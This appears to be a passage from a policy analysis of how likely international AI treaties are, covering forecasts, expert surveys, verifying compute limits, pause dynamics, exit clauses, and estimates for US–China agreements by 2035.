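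The two questions about a general AI treaty appear in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. If being "party to" a treaty means being bound by it, the forecasts imply that a treaty signed by both the United States and China would have about a 62 per cent chance of binding both by the same date. That seems high, given that both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and neither has ratified it. The phrase "controls or monitors" is also broad enough that a modest agreement to report AI incidents might satisfy it.

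These forecasts fell as well. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* had given a 35 per cent chance in December 2024 that the US and China would both sign by 2030. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) still gave a 19 per cent chance in July 2025 that both would be party to a treaty by 2030.

The 9 per cent forecast for limits on frontier AI, from a list of Metaculus questions, is the most recent and draws on the most forecasters (144, compared with 22 to 48 for the other questions in the table). But an "agreement" need not be a treaty, so the chance of a binding limit before 2029 should be lower than 9 per cent. All these forecasts predate the Shenzhen meeting and the Geneva conference, which seem to have changed the chances of an agreement between the two countries and of a wider treaty in opposite directions.

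Foreign policy experts are also pessimistic about global rules. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries would follow common, enforced rules. The median score was 29, and more than 80 per cent of respondents gave a score below 50. These scores are not probabilities of a treaty. Most respondents were members of the Council, and 84 per cent of those who gave their location lived in North America.

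More respondents chose an agreement between the United States and China than any other option as the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement. This is consistent with the older cases, in which a treaty bound the leading powers only after at least one of them had sponsored it.

### Whether rivals could check limits on frontier AI

A treaty on frontier AI (the most capable models) would have to limit something inspectors can observe. Most proposals would limit the specialised chips that developers use to train and run these models.

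*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. They acknowledge that the political will for this treaty does not yet exist.

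Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that governments could start to check compliance immediately in some ways, since inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras without new technology. But most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. These included tamper-resistant devices that would reveal what a chip was doing without exposing a company's secrets. They think better verification could encourage agreements.

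Finding hidden chips may be the weakest part of verifying a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focused on monitoring known facilities. Tracking new chips is also feasible, because a few companies make the essential parts. But satellites reliably find only data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times the number the draft treaty allows. Public investigators had located facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although they were looking only for large sites and intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

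As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, a violator needs fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Limiting chips also does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines how governments could check a ban on certain research. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could help, but inspectors have no physical site to visit when the violation is a new algorithm.

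### Slow treaties and fast technology

The five older treaties that took effect did so 4 to 28 years after the first declaration, with a median of 6 years. AI changes much faster than the weapons those treaties covered. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, computing power would grow about 4,000-fold in six years, and a limit that seemed strict in the first draft could be out of date before it took effect.

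Gan's model also shows why an agreement could weaken after it took effect. In Gan's example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, it would need only 5.7 months if it restarted after two years. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would have to monitor more closely. The monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

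The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would fail from the start if it cost twice as much. The AI Futures Project's published proposal, Plan A, envisages a five-year pause by the United States and China. Gan's numbers are based on an assumed scenario, so they are not a forecast of when a real agreement would fail, but the mechanism is plausible wherever the means of cheating keep growing under a treaty.

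### Exit clauses

Governments join treaties more readily if they can leave. Finke reviewed comparable agreements on arms and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most let a member leave after giving notice, often by citing "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave its 1972 treaty with Moscow on missile defences. A treaty can therefore satisfy the strong form of the claim for thirty years and then no longer satisfy it because a member has left.

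For an agreement that caps the computation used in training, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, a new organisation to propose when members could relax the cap, and withdrawal with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could catch up, since the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct. About 72 per cent of the treaties in Koremenos and Nau's sample require at least that much notice.

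A short notice period for withdrawal makes governments more willing to join a treaty, since they can leave quickly if they decide that joining was a mistake. It also makes the treaty less valuable to the other members. Notice helps only against a government that leaves openly. The Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests in secret, and a government planning to break an AI agreement could also prepare in secret before announcing anything. A treaty therefore needs inspections as well as an exit clause.

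### Is AI too useful to restrain?

The main argument against expecting a treaty is that AI is worth far more to governments than poison gas or anthrax was. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and rates it as harder to restrain on most of them. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones. AI could bring both military advantage and economic growth, so an agreement that restrained only armies or only companies would leave the other group with a reason to keep developing it. The ratings are qualitative judgements, but the argument fits the older cases, in which leading powers mostly gave up what they could do without.

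Verification could also be dangerous. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so this danger could make a real agreement fail sooner than in the model.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that decades of negotiation have produced no verification system for biological weapons, partly because research that could be used to make them also has peaceful uses and many laboratories can do it. Both problems apply to AI. But the paper notes that experts who recognise the geopolitical obstacles still believe substantive agreements are possible.

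Scholars of arms control can also reply that a treaty need not restrain a whole technology. The chemical weapons treaty left a large chemical industry in place, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty let nuclear powers keep testing underground. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions that help arms control succeed. It adds that states generally enforce such agreements through reciprocity, because each knows that others may respond to a violation by building the weapon themselves. Gan points out that cooperation is easier when few players share a large stake, and two countries currently lead in frontier AI.

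This reply works better for narrow agreements than for broad ones. The United States and China would give up little by agreeing to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons or to report dangerous incidents. They would give up much more by capping the capability of their best models, unless they came to see those models as a serious danger to themselves. A reasonable estimate is that, by the end of 2035, there is about a 25 per cent chance of a narrow, binding agreement on AI between the two countries and about a 5 per cent chance of binding limits on frontier development. Both numbers are less certain than those for autonomous weapons, because the technology and governments' views of it could change a great deal in nine years.

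### What should change the estimates

The most informative sign in Geneva would be Russia accepting the word "negotiate". If that raised the chance of a binding agreement from 10 to 30 per cent, the central estimate for the CCW chain would triple to almost 4 per cent. An American draft protocol would justify at least as large an increase, because it would give the process the sponsor it lacks.

Outside the CCW, an invitation to a treaty conference with a set date would complete the first step of that chain and raise the chance of a treaty in force from 34 to 68 per cent. The chance that such a treaty binds all three leading powers would still be below 1 per cent.

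For frontier AI, a joint text from the United States and China that defines an incident and sets a deadline for reporting it would be a good sign, especially if both published the same wording. Trial inspections of each other's data centres would be a better sign, because a government that planned to cheat would have more to lose from them. More than 70 per cent of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. An accident might do so if both governments felt threatened by it, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis, but one that each blamed on the other could make governance less coherent.

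The estimates should fall if more states leave the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, if the experts in Geneva spend 2027 arguing about procedure, or if autonomous weapons prove decisive in a major war. They should also fall if developers find ways to train the most capable models on small, scattered groups of chips. Another lopsided vote in the General Assembly should hardly change them, because the United States switched its vote to no despite earlier ones.
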